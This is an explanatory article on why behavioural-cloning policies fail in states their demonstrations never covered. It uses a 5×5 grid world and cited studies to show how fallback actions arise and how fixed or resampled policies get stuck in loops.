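# Why imitation learning agents fail in states their demonstrations never reached, and how these gaps produce loops

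## What behavioural cloning trains a policy to do

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, human or otherwise. Its simplest and most widely used form, behavioural cloning, trains the program on a record of what the expert did in each situation, much as an image classifier is trained on labelled photographs. Pomerleau's ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van from camera images, was an early example, and the method is still common in robotics, self-driving cars and games. The record doesn't show what to do in situations the expert never encountered, so a program that reaches one may fail, sometimes by repeating the same few moves forever.

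People use imitation learning when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) give the example of a robot grasping objects. A person can easily demonstrate a good grasp, but it is hard to write a numerical score that rewards only good grasps. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs both such a score and practice. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out that practice can be costly or unsafe for a physical robot, and that a learner may exploit a badly designed score in ways its designer did not intend.

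### The basic terms

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent is in a *state*, a description of its situation such as the angles of a robot's joints or the cell a piece occupies on a board. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and often chance. The standard theory requires the state to include everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. A robot that sees only what is in front of its camera lacks some of this information. The usual remedy, which Santana (2025) describes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, is to give the agent its last few observations along with the current one.

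A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, even states that nobody thought about when training it. The notation π(a|s) stands for the probability that policy π gives to action a in state s. In any one state, these probabilities add up to 1.

The *expert* is the person or program whose behaviour the policy learns to copy. It may be a human with a joystick, a hand-written controller or another trained policy, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) allows for several experts. The expert need not be especially good. Foster and colleagues assume nothing about the quality of the expert's policy and measure success only by how close the copy comes to it. A *demonstration* is the sequence of states in one recorded run of the expert, with the action the expert took in each.

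A *rollout* is one run of a policy in the environment, and the *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in a run. A rollout has the same form as a demonstration, but the policy's own actions, rather than the demonstrator's, determine which states come next.

*Reward* is a number that the environment gives after each action to mark how desirable the result was. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with *discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The discounted return is therefore r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there onward. Behavioural cloning uses none of these quantities in training, but we need them to measure how well the trained policy performs.

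### A grid world

A small grid environment illustrates these terms. It has 5 columns and 5 rows, and each cell is a state, written (column, row), with row 1 at the bottom. The agent starts at (1,1), and a run ends when it reaches the goal at (5,1) or when the horizon runs out. The four actions, left, right, up and down, each move the agent one cell, but a move into a wall leaves it where it is. In the basic version, moves never slip.

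```
row 5    .    .    .    .    .
row 4    .    .    .    .    .
row 3    .    .    .    .    .
row 2    .    .    .    .    .
row 1    S>   >    >    >    G
col      1    2    3    4    5
```

The expert always walks right along row 1, so every demonstration consists of the same four state-action pairs: right in (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) and (4,1). Of the 24 cells other than the goal, these four have data and the other 20, shown as dots in the diagram, have none. Recording more demonstrations wouldn't cover those 20 cells, because even a thousand would yield 4,000 pairs from the same four cells.

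Suppose the move into the goal earns a reward of 1 and every other move earns 0. With γ = 0.9, the expert's four-move run has a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. An agent that takes eight moves gets 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and one that never reaches the goal gets 0.

### The objective

Behavioural cloning pools the pairs from all the demonstrations into one dataset and looks for the policy that minimises

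L(π) = −(1/M) Σⱼ log π(aⱼ|sⱼ)

Here M is the number of recorded pairs, sⱼ is the state in the j-th pair and aⱼ is the action the expert took there. Σⱼ adds up the terms for all M pairs, and dividing by M gives their average. The logarithm is natural, and it is zero or negative because a probability is at most 1, so the minus sign turns it into a penalty. The penalty for a pair is 0 if the policy gives the expert's action probability 1, 0.69 at probability 0.5, 2.3 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

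The formula comes from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the policy under which the recorded data would have been most probable. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) write out the probability of a whole demonstration as a product of the probability of the first state, the probability the policy gives to each action, and the probability that each action leads to the state that followed. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the first state and the state transitions do not depend on the policy, so they do not affect which policy is best and can be dropped. Maximising the remaining sum of log π(a|s) is equivalent to minimising the average above.

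When there are few enough states to list, the policy that minimises the loss matches the expert's action frequencies in each state with data. If the expert passed through a state ten times and went left on three of them, the policy goes left there with probability 0.3. In the grid world the expert never varies, so the policy gives "right" probability 1 in each of the four cells, and the loss is zero.

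If the expert sometimes takes different actions in the same state, the lowest possible training loss is above zero. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) splits the loss, in the limit of unlimited data, into two parts. The first measures how far the policy's action probabilities differ from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits, and the second is the expert's own unpredictability, which no policy can reduce. If the expert tosses a fair coin between two actions in every state, a perfect copy still has a loss of 0.69. A policy can therefore have a high training loss and still copy the expert well, while a low loss is evidence only about the states the expert visits.

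Real problems have too many states to list in a table, so the policy is usually a neural network. Training shuffles the state-action pairs, splits them into small batches and adjusts the network's weights slightly after each batch to reduce the loss. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the loss is usually the squared distance between the network's action and the expert's. Language models train on the logarithmic loss too, with the text so far as the state and the next piece of text as the action.

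### What the objective leaves out

The formula contains no reward term, so it does not distinguish a harmless mistake from a ruinous one. Suppose two policies each go right in cell (4,1), next to the goal, with probability 0.9. The first puts the remaining 0.1 on "down", which bumps into the wall and wastes a step. The second puts it on "up", which takes the agent out of row 1 into a cell with no data. Both policies incur the same penalty for that cell, 0.105. But reward is ultimately the measure that matters. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) defines the learner's shortfall as the difference between its expected total reward and the expert's, under a reward function that the learner never observes.

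The same example shows that the objective also omits what an action causes. The demonstrations contain some of this information, since they record states in order, but the derivation removed it along with the environment's terms, and shuffling the pairs discards the order as well. Xu and colleagues observe that the objective does not link the choices at different steps, so the term for one step is unaffected by where that step leads. This omission is also much of the method's appeal, because recorded pairs are enough to train a policy. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that behavioural cloning requires no knowledge of the environment's dynamics or of the reward function.

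The loss is a sum over recorded state-action pairs, so a state that appears in no demonstration adds nothing to it. In the grid world, a policy that goes right in the four cells of row 1 has zero loss whatever it does in the other 20. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, such policies that always take the same action in a given cell. Some of them return to row 1 from every other cell and others never reach the goal once they leave row 1, but they all have the same loss. Using a different measure of error, such as the squared distance or the number of wrong actions, would not change this, because it would still need a recorded action to compare with.

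### Covariate shift

In ordinary supervised learning these gaps do limited harm, because the model is used on inputs from the same source as its training data. If a classifier mislabels one photograph, the mistake doesn't change the next photograph it receives. But a policy's output affects its next input. One wrong turn by a driving policy changes its camera image a second later, and every state after that.

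Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, express the problem with two averages. The state distribution d(π) is the share of its steps that policy π spends in each state when it runs. The goal is a policy with low error averaged over d(π), its own states, but behavioural cloning minimises the error averaged over d(expert), the expert's states. The first average is awkward to work with because changing the policy also changes d(π), and in an unknown environment one can find d(π) only by running the policy, whereas the second average requires only the recordings.

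This kind of mismatch is called *covariate shift*. The inputs in use follow a different distribution from the inputs in training, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. In imitation learning, the right answer is what the expert would do in that state, and only the frequency of the states changes. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) traces the shift to the feedback from a policy's actions to its later inputs. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) uses the term differently, for a dataset in which the mix of states differs from the mix the expert visits. This fault in the recordings can exist before any cloned policy has run.

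Something must make the policy depart from the expert before feedback can produce a shift. Santana lists several causes, including a network too small to reproduce the expert's behaviour, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, delays in carrying out commands, and chance in the environment. If none of these is present, the two distributions can coincide. In the grid world, a policy that starts at (1,1), goes right with probability 1 in all four cells and never slips will retrace the demonstrations exactly, so the 20 empty cells do not matter.

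A fitted network rarely gets that far, because the softmax function, which most such networks use to turn their outputs into probabilities, gives every action a probability above zero. Suppose training stops with "right" at 0.97 in each of the four cells and the other three actions at 0.01 each. The training loss is then 0.03, which is low. An agent that always takes the most probable action would still walk straight to the goal, unless a slip or a different starting cell put it somewhere else. But if the agent samples its actions from these probabilities, it steps up out of row 1 before reaching the goal in about four rollouts out of a hundred, and enters cells where training provided no target action.

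## What the policy does in a state with no demonstrations

Suppose the agent in the grid world steps up from (3,1) to (3,2). This is an *unvisited state*, one that appears in no demonstration. The trained policy still has an action for it, called its *fallback action*. Because the demonstrations don't determine this action, it depends on how a programmer filled the empty rows of a table, or on how a neural network responds to inputs unlike its training examples.

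### Why the data leave the action open

In the basic grid the start is fixed and moves never slip, so the probability that a policy π reproduces one demonstration is a product of four factors:

π(right|(1,1)) × π(right|(2,1)) × π(right|(3,1)) × π(right|(4,1))

A thousand demonstrations raise this product to the thousandth power, but they add no factor for (3,2). A plot of the data's likelihood against the probability of going down in (3,2) is therefore a horizontal line. Training adjusts a policy by following the slope of the loss, and the slope with respect to this probability is zero.

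Rajaraman and colleagues define the set of policies that tie. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, the set of mimicking policies is

Π_mimic(D) = {π : πₜ(s) = the expert's action, for every step t and every state s that some demonstration in D visits at step t}

Here D is the dataset, and each π is deterministic, meaning that it gives a single action rather than a set of probabilities. If the policy uses the same rule at every step, the set has 4²⁰ members for this grid, the 1.1 trillion policies counted earlier. The definition also allows a separate rule for each step, which leaves more cases without data. The expert is in (3,1) only at step 3, so an agent that arrives there at step 4, after bumping into a wall, has no recorded action to copy. With a horizon of 4, there are 96 combinations of cell and step, only four of them with data, so the set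 has 4⁹² members, or about 10⁵⁵. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood offers no rule for choosing among these policies, which all fit the data equally well.

Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief with data, also gives no reason to prefer one action over another in a state with no demonstrations. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) uses an example with three states and two actions. It describes the belief about how often the expert takes the first action in a state by a Beta distribution with parameters n₁ + 1 and n₂ + 1, where n₁ and n₂ count how often each action was recorded in that state. Ten recordings of the first action and none of the second give a belief concentrated near 1, with a mean of 0.92. In the state the expert never visits, both counts are zero, so the belief is still the prior, which is uniform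 between 0 and 1.

### The MIMIC-EMP rule

A learner still has to output something. The rule that Rajaraman and colleagues analyse, MIMIC-EMP, copies the expert's observed frequencies where it can and otherwise picks at random:

π̂ₜ(a|s) = nₜ(s,a) / nₜ(s) if nₜ(s) > 0

π̂ₜ(a|s) = 1/|A| if nₜ(s) = 0

Here nₜ(s) is the number of demonstrations in state s at step t, nₜ(s,a) is the number of those in which the expert then takes action a, and |A| is the number of available actions. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) treat the same rule as the natural tabular form of behavioural cloning. The second line is a convention, not an estimate of what the expert would do. Rajaraman and colleagues' performance guarantee for a deterministic expert holds for every mimicking policy, whatever it does in the unvisited states.

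In a small example from Xu and colleagues, a run lasts two steps and starts in state A or state B with equal probability. The expert's action earns a reward of 1 in either state, while the other action earns nothing and leads to a dead end with no rewards. The two demonstrations both happen to start in A, and one moves to B for its second step. MIMIC-EMP therefore has no data for B at step 1 and picks either action there with equal probability. The agent starts in B half the time and chooses wrongly in half of those runs, so it loses both rewards in a quarter of all runs, an average loss of 0.5 out of 2. A policy that used one rule for both steps would have copied the expert's action in B from the second step and lost nothing. How much the demonstrations cover therefore depends partly on what the policy treats as the same state.

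### What decides the fallback action

In a table of action counts, the row for (3,2) contains four zeros. A program that looks for the largest count usually returns the first one in a tie, so the agent's action depends on the order in which the programmer listed the actions. If the order is left, right, up, down, the agent goes left in (3,2) and in the other 19 unvisited cells. If "down" came first, the agent would step from (3,2) back to row 1.

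Under MIMIC-EMP, each of the four actions has probability 0.25 in (3,2), so if the program samples from these probabilities, the agent returns to (3,1) on its next move one time in four. If the program takes the most probable action instead, the four actions tie again and the agent goes left.

Another approach is to copy the action from the nearest recorded state. The distance from (3,2) is 1 to (3,1), about 1.4 to (2,1) and (4,1), and about 2.2 to (1,1). The expert went right in (3,1), so the agent goes right in (3,2). The choice of distance measure doesn't matter here because the expert went right in all four recorded cells, but in most problems it matters a great deal.

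A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so training on four cells also changes its output in the other 20. In the simplest case, the network is a single layer of weights that start at zero, and its inputs are the column and row numbers. Every training example has the answer "right", so training raises the bias for "right", a constant added to that action's score for every input. It also raises the weight on the row number, because the row is always 1 in the data and therefore acts like a second bias. In row 2 that weight contributes twice as much to the score, so the network outputs "right" in (3,2) with more confidence than in (3,1), where it had data.

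Larger networks can behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The predictions tended towards a constant, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. With logarithmic loss, that guess is the frequency of each label in the training data; for a policy trained with squared error, it would be the average action. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's bias terms dominated the output. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. They did not test policies, but if the result carries over, a driving network trained mostly on straight roads will lean towards "straight" in an unfamiliar scene, even on a bend. In the grid, the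 most common action is "right", so this tendency gives the same action in (3,2) as the nearest recorded state.

Diffusion policies, which refine random noise step by step into a short sequence of actions, seem to fall back on specific recorded motions rather than an average. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different place each time. They scored each output by its resemblance to the training data, with 1 for an exact replay of a recorded sequence and 0.5 for a path halfway between the two closest. The scores stayed near 1 when they added distracting objects, and the policy replayed a recorded motion even when they showed it a picture of a cat or a dog. On unfamiliar images it reverted to one or two sequences. A robot with such a policy can make a smooth, expert-looking movement that was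 recorded in a different scene.

The type of network can matter in unvisited states even when it doesn't change the error on held-out data. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared policies on a simulated task in which a robot hangs up a tool. Ordinary regression networks and flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, had the same error on held-out expert data. The researchers then perturbed the expert's runs to create unfamiliar states, and measured how far each policy's actions strayed from the range of expert actions in neighbouring states. The flow policies and a simplified two-step version stayed closer to that range, but Pan and colleagues know of no mechanism that explains why. Held-out data could not have revealed the difference, because they come from the expert's runs and have the same gaps as the training data.

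Chance also affects what a policy does in a state with no demonstrations. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) used this in a car-racing game. They trained five networks from different random starting weights, each on its own resampling of the same demonstrations, so that all five would fit the data but extrapolate differently elsewhere. Brantley and colleagues, who introduced the method, expect such policies to agree where the expert has been and disagree where it has not. In the grid, however, five networks trained only on "right" as a target will probably all go right in (3,2), so their agreement doesn't prove that the cell has data.

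### Three kinds of zero probability

A count of zero can have several causes, and the cause determines whether more demonstrations from the same expert will help.

| What has a count of zero | Example | Can more demonstrations from the same expert fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| A state the expert never reaches | (3,2) in the basic grid | No |
| A state the expert reaches rarely, and the sample missed | (3,2) in a grid where the expert sometimes slips | Yes, eventually |
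| An action the expert never takes in a state it visits | "up" in (3,1) | No, and the policy should copy the zero |

In the basic grid, the expert has zero probability of being in (3,2). *Feedback in Imitation Learning* places such states in its hardest category when the policy also cannot match the expert perfectly, because an error may then take the agent where no recording shows how to recover. To get demonstrations for this cell, someone has to change what gets recorded, for instance by starting the expert there.

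Suppose the floor is slippery and the expert slides up into (3,2) in one run out of a hundred. The chance that 50 demonstrations all miss the cell is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. With 300 demonstrations it falls to about 5 per cent. A demonstration that includes the slip also records the expert's next move, which is the correction the policy lacked. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* describes this more favourable case, in which the expert visits every state with at least some small probability. Covering every state may still take a great many demonstrations. A state that comes up in one run in 10,000 is missing from 1,000 demonstrations about 90 per cent of the time. The combined probability of all the missing states, called the missing mass, can be estimated from the data.

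The zero for "up" in (3,1) is different because the demonstrations cover that cell, so the policy has an action to copy. They don't show where "up" leads, but that matters only if the agent goes up anyway.

An action can also get zero probability by chance. If the expert goes up in 5 per cent of its visits to a state, there is about a 60 per cent chance that ten visits will include no "up", and MIMIC-EMP will then give "up" a probability of zero. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that missing actions like this can keep a policy from matching the expert. For any positive ε up to 1/8, they construct cases where, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, there is at least a 50 per cent chance that no policy limited to the cloned policy's actions comes within ε of the expert's expected reward. More demonstrations do repair this kind of gap.

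The counts alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, because a zero looks the same whatever its cause. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of the expert and the environment, such as whether slips, different starting positions or the expert's own variability could ever produce the missing state or action.

### When the fallback action is right

A policy can act correctly in a state its demonstrations never reached. When the state is a camera image or finely measured joint angles, a rollout almost never repeats a recorded state exactly, yet cloned policies do drive cars and grasp objects. This works because the right action in a new state is often the same as the action in a similar recorded state, or lies between the actions in several of them.

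Suppose an expert driver steers 2° to the right when the car is 10 cm left of the lane's centre, and 2° to the left when it is 10 cm to the right. A network that fits a straight line through these two points will steer 1° to the right at 5 cm left of centre, which is sensible even though that state was never recorded. At 60 cm left, the same line gives 12°. That might be a good correction at walking pace and a dangerous one on a motorway, and the two recorded points are not enough to determine which. Averaging can fail even between recorded states. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left from one position and on the right from another, the average of the two actions steers the car straight into it.

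Some experiments support relying on neighbours. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) trains a network to predict an action from the nearest recorded states, the expert's actions in them, and their offsets from the current state. It reports gains of 15 to 46 per cent over standard behavioural cloning in simulated control and robotic manipulation, with no extra demonstrations. He et al. found that a plain lookup table, which finds the closest recorded image and replays its action sequence, matched a diffusion policy on relatively small datasets. But the neighbours have to be close enough to be relevant. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022) warns that behavioural cloning can quickly fail in unseen states when the dataset is small compared with the number of possible states and actions, as it often is with images.

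In the grid, "right" is a good action in (3,2), whether or not the expert would have chosen it, because the shortest route to the goal from there takes three moves and can begin with either "right" or "down". Going right brings the agent closer to the goal in 16 of the 20 unvisited cells, which are all the unvisited cells in columns 1 to 4. In the other four, above the goal in column 5, the agent runs into the wall. But an agent that keeps going right from any of the 16 will end up in one of those four.

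## How a wrong action becomes a loop in a grid world

An agent that copies the expert exactly never leaves row 1 of the basic grid. It reaches an unvisited cell only if the environment pushes it there, it starts in a different cell, or its fitted policy contains an error.

In the grid worlds of *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022), the agent has a 10 per cent chance at each step of moving in a direction it didn't choose. Suppose the expert gave its demonstrations without these random moves, but the cloned policy runs with them, and the 10 per cent is split evenly among the three other directions. About 14 per cent of rollouts then slip up into row 2 before they reach the goal.

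A new starting cell can do the same without any slips. Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan, in *Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations*, tested a cloned taxi driver on a 10×10 grid and started each test run in a random state. With few demonstrations, the clone met a state without data in over 60 per cent of runs. It then called a human for help, so the experiment doesn't show what it would have done alone.

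With a small fitting error, as in the policy that gives "right" a probability of 0.97, the agent leaves row 1 only if it samples its actions. If the fit were worse and "up" were the most probable action in (3,1), an agent that always takes the most probable action would leave row 1 in every run.

### Tracing the fallback actions

The agent starts in (3,2), marked A below, and takes the same fallback action in all 20 unvisited cells. The diagram shows its path when that action is "up" and when it is "right", with an X where each path ends.

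```
row 5    .    .    X    .    .
row 4    .    .    ^    .    .
row 3    .    .    ^    .    .
row 2    .    .    A    >    X
row 1    S>   >    >    >    G
col      1    2    3    4    5
```

If the fallback is "up", the agent moves to (3,3), (3,4) and (3,5). The next "up" runs into the wall, so the agent stays in (3,5). Its state hasn't changed, so the policy outputs "up" again, and this repeats until the episode reaches its horizon.

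If the fallback is "right", the agent moves through (4,2) to (5,2), one cell above the goal, and then bumps into the right-hand wall forever. If the fallback is "left", which a table program may choose because it comes first in a tie, the agent gets stuck in the same way against the left-hand wall at (1,2), just above the start. "Down" is the only constant fallback that works from (3,2), because it takes the agent to (3,1), where the policy has data and the goal is two moves away.

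In Santana's 5×5 grid, every bump earns a reward of −1. An agent that learned from rewards would come to value "right" less in (5,2), but a cloned policy does not learn from them, so its behavior there does not change however many times it bumps.

A policy that picks each move at random, as MIMIC-EMP does in states without data, eventually gets back to row 1. Let Tₖ be the average number of steps this takes from row k, and let p be the probability of "up", which is the same as that of "down" (here 1/4). Moving left or right takes a step but doesn't change the row.

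In row 5, "up" is a bump, so the agent leaves that row only by going down, which takes 1/p steps on average. Hence T₅ − T₄ = 1/p = 4. For row 4,

T₄ = 1 + pT₅ + pT₃ + (1 − 2p)T₄

which rearranges to T₄ − T₃ = 1/p + (T₅ − T₄) = 8. The same equation holds for rows 3 and 2, so each difference is 4 larger than the one above it: T₃ − T₂ = 12 and T₂ − T₁ = 16. Since T₁ is 0, the average return takes 16 steps from row 2 and 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 = 40 steps from row 5. For other values of p, the average from row 2 is 4/p.

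The runs vary widely around the average. Half of the runs from row 2 are back within four steps, while about 9 per cent are still away after 50. Once back, the agent is either at the goal or at most four moves from it.

Some researchers choose this fallback deliberately. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), the cloned agent on a 9×9 grid acts randomly wherever it has no data. Acting randomly prevents the permanent bumping described above, so the results may make cloning look better than it would with a network that always takes its most probable action. Neural networks don't automatically act randomly outside their data, but *XQCfD* (2026) describes a choice of network features that brings the action probabilities close to uniform there.

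### Why a fixed policy must finish or loop

The traces for "up", "right" and "left" all end in a loop of one cell, but loops can be longer. If the policy goes up in (3,2) and down in (3,3), the agent moves back and forth between the two. If it goes right in (3,2), up in (4,2), left in (4,3) and down in (3,3), the agent walks around a square. Every loop in this grid has either one cell, at a wall, or an even number of cells, because each successful move switches the sum of column and row between even and odd.

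With a fixed deterministic policy in a deterministic world, there is no third possibility besides finishing and looping. More exactly, if the world has n states, the agent reaches a terminal state or completes a first lap of a loop within n steps. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 objects cannot go into n boxes without two of them sharing a box:

1. Follow the agent for n steps and write down its states, s₀, s₁, ..., sₙ. If one of them is terminal, the run is over.
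2. Otherwise the list has n + 1 entries but there are only n states, so some state appears twice. Call the two entries sᵢ and sⱼ, with i < j.
3. The policy takes the same action in both, and the world responds in the same way, so sᵢ₊₁ = sⱼ₊₁. By the same argument sᵢ₊₂ = sⱼ₊₂, and so on. The agent repeats the states from sᵢ to sⱼ₋₁ for ever.

We can tighten the bound for the grid. If the policy copies the expert correctly in row 1, every cell there leads to the goal, so any loop must lie entirely within the 20 unvisited cells. An agent that starts in one of those cells and hasn't reached row 1 after 20 steps will never reach it.

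*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) applies the same reasoning to a simulated robot that steers by laser distance readings. It shows a 12-step trajectory in which the robot keeps turning right until it returns to its first state. Because the controller is deterministic, the robot then turns right forever. The controller was not trained by imitation, but the proof does not depend on how the policy was produced.

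The proof assumes a deterministic world. In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026), the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in an adjacent one. If we use this rule in our grid and split the remaining 0.2 evenly, an agent that always chooses "right" slips up or down with probability 0.1 each. These slips can free the agent from a loop, although they can also push it into states its demonstrations never reached. With p = 0.1, the formula 4/p gives an average of 40 steps from (5,2) to the goal.

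The number of states must be finite too, and small enough for the bound to be useful. A robot with a camera can circle through nearly identical states without repeating one exactly, and the pigeonhole argument doesn't apply to that case.

### Fixed and resampled actions in a corridor

An arbitrary fixed policy and a random one both lack data in the unvisited cells, but they behave very differently. For example, suppose a corridor has five unvisited cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a known cell to the left of cell 1 and a wall to the right of cell 5. The agent starts in cell 5 and can go left or right.

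First, suppose that a single coin toss for each cell permanently sets the policy's action there to "left" or "right". The agent has to move left through all five cells to get back, so all five actions must be "left". The probability of this is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. Otherwise, the agent never gets back. If the action in cell 3 is "right", for example, an agent that arrives from cell 4 returns to cell 4, where the action is still "left", and it moves between the two cells forever.

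If the agent instead tosses a new coin at every step, it needs 2 steps on average to get from cell 5 to cell 4 for the first time, by the same argument as for the rows of the grid. It then needs 4 more to reach cell 3, and 6, 8 and 10 for the remaining moves, for an average total of 30. About 2 per cent of runs are still in the corridor after 100 steps, but the probability of never getting out is zero.

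| Unvisited cells | Chance of return with fixed random actions | Average steps to return with resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 5 | 3% | 30 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 110 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 420 |

Tolpin describes this as the difference between committing to a policy and resampling each action. Tolpin's planning algorithm draws an action the first time it reaches a state and reuses it on every later visit, as in the corridor with fixed coins.

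Randomness also wastes steps when the policy has a good idea of the right action. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, studied an agent that sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it is correct. Reinforcement learning produced a deterministic policy, which on new pictures either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess forever. Among policies that don't use earlier guesses, the best one chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct.

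If two labels have chances of 0.9 and 0.1, this rule guesses them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and takes 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 guesses on average. Guessing in proportion to the chances themselves takes 2 on average. Always guessing the likelier label succeeds on the first guess 90% of the time but never succeeds otherwise, so its average is infinite.

Real cloned policies often lie between the fixed and random extremes. Suppose the network gives "right" a probability of 0.97 in (5,2) and each other action 0.01, and the program samples. The agent then takes an average of 1/0.03, or about 33, steps to choose another action, and about 5 per cent of runs are still bumping after 100 steps. That action is "down" only a third of the time. After "left" or "up", the agent is in another unvisited cell, where it will probably go right again. If the probabilities are the same in all 20 cells,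 p is 0.01 and returning from row 2 takes 400 steps on average. In a run of 50 or 100 steps, this policy would look much like one with a permanent loop.

An agent can assign an even higher probability to one action in an unvisited cell. The single-layer network, for example, gave "right" a higher probability as the row number increased. If that probability is 0.999, the agent takes 1,000 steps on average to choose a different move.

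### Traps made by the environment and traps made by the policy

An agent bumping into the wall at (5,2) could leave at any time by taking another action. In an *absorbing state*, no action lets the agent leave. An agent that enters lava in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* earns nothing for the rest of the run, whatever it does. Tolpin's grids have green swamp cells, where an agent loses 5 points on entry and can never leave. The environment creates these traps, and even the expert couldn't escape from one, so a policy can only avoid entering them.

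A policy creates a trap when it never leaves a set of states, even though other actions would lead out. *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning* (2015) uses a similar set in a proof, one in which an agent following its policy can always stay without reaching a reward. In Janson's *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (2024), one mistake takes the agent to a state that the expert never visits. The cloned policy chooses a different action there than the expert would, and the agent receives no reward from then on.

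With a map of the world, we can tell whether a loop comes from the policy or from the lack of any route to the goal. We start at the goal and mark every state from which some action leads to it, then repeat this from each marked state until no new states can be marked. If a loop runs through marked states, the policy causes it, since a route to the goal exists. In the basic grid, all 24 cells get marked, so the policy causes every loop. Adding a ring of lava around some cells would leave the cells inside the ring unmarked.

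The distinction matters for random fallbacks, because random moves can take the agent out of a policy's loop and into an absorbing state. If all of row 3 is lava and the agent starts again in (3,2), a policy that always goes right still bumps harmlessly at (5,2). If the agent moves uniformly at random instead, its first vertical move is equally likely to be up or down, so that move takes it into the lava half the time.

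### Memory and clocks

In the pigeonhole proof, the state includes everything that affects the policy's choice. If that choice also depends on the step number, the state is a pair of cell and step number, and no pair can occur twice in one run. An agent can still bump into the wall at (5,2) until the horizon, but only if its policy selects "right" there at every step.

How much a policy gains from seeing the step number depends on how it chooses actions in states the demonstrations never reached. Suppose that in the corridor, a separate coin toss sets the action in advance for every pair of cell and step. The agent then gets a new draw each time it comes back to a cell, so the return again takes 30 steps on average over the coin tosses, although the finished policy is deterministic. Seeing the step number doesn't help a network that outputs "right" in every unfamiliar state.

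A clock also has a drawback. If the policy uses a separate rule for each step, an agent that gets back to row 1 late has no recorded action to copy there, even though the demonstrations passed through row 1.

Memory enlarges the state in a similar way. With m possible memory contents, the 24 cells become 24m combined states. A policy that reads its current cell and the three before it has up to 24⁴, or about 330,000, possible inputs, so in principle it could move for a long time before repeating one. But after it bumps into the wall three times from (5,2), all four cells it reads are (5,2), and its input is constant from then on.

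Ross and colleagues saw such a failure in the video game *Super Mario Bros.* Their cloned policy read the last four images and the last six actions, yet Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed Mario right next to an obstacle. Jumping would have freed him, so it was the policy that kept him stuck. The distance he covered stopped improving as they added more expert data. A policy that reads its past actions can also get into a loop if it learns to repeat them.

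Memory does help if the policy uses it to rule out actions that have failed. In the clothing task of Ghosh and colleagues, an agent that tried the labels in order of confidence and never repeated a wrong one did better on new pictures than the deterministic agent. With the two labels above, this agent needs 1.1 guesses on average. Similarly, an agent in (5,2) would need to notice that "right" had failed and try something else. But the grid expert never bumps into a wall, so its demonstrations contain no example of this.

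### Loops in published experiments

The closest published match to these traces comes from pathfinding for teams of robots that move from cell to cell on a grid, as in a warehouse. In *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to imitate a planning program. When they always used the policy's preferred action, robots often moved back and forth between two positions without getting closer to their goals, even though training had included extra expert solutions to problems on which the policy had failed. Sampling actions instead made the policy more robust but produced more wasted moves. Robots in a crowded warehouse also block each other, so the policy's gaps may not be the only cause.

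*MAPF-GPT* (Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy for the same problem on a billion recorded pairs of observations and actions. The policy samples its actions and takes each robot's last five moves as input. Neither feature guarantees progress, but sampling eventually breaks a two-cell loop as long as some other action has a reasonable probability.

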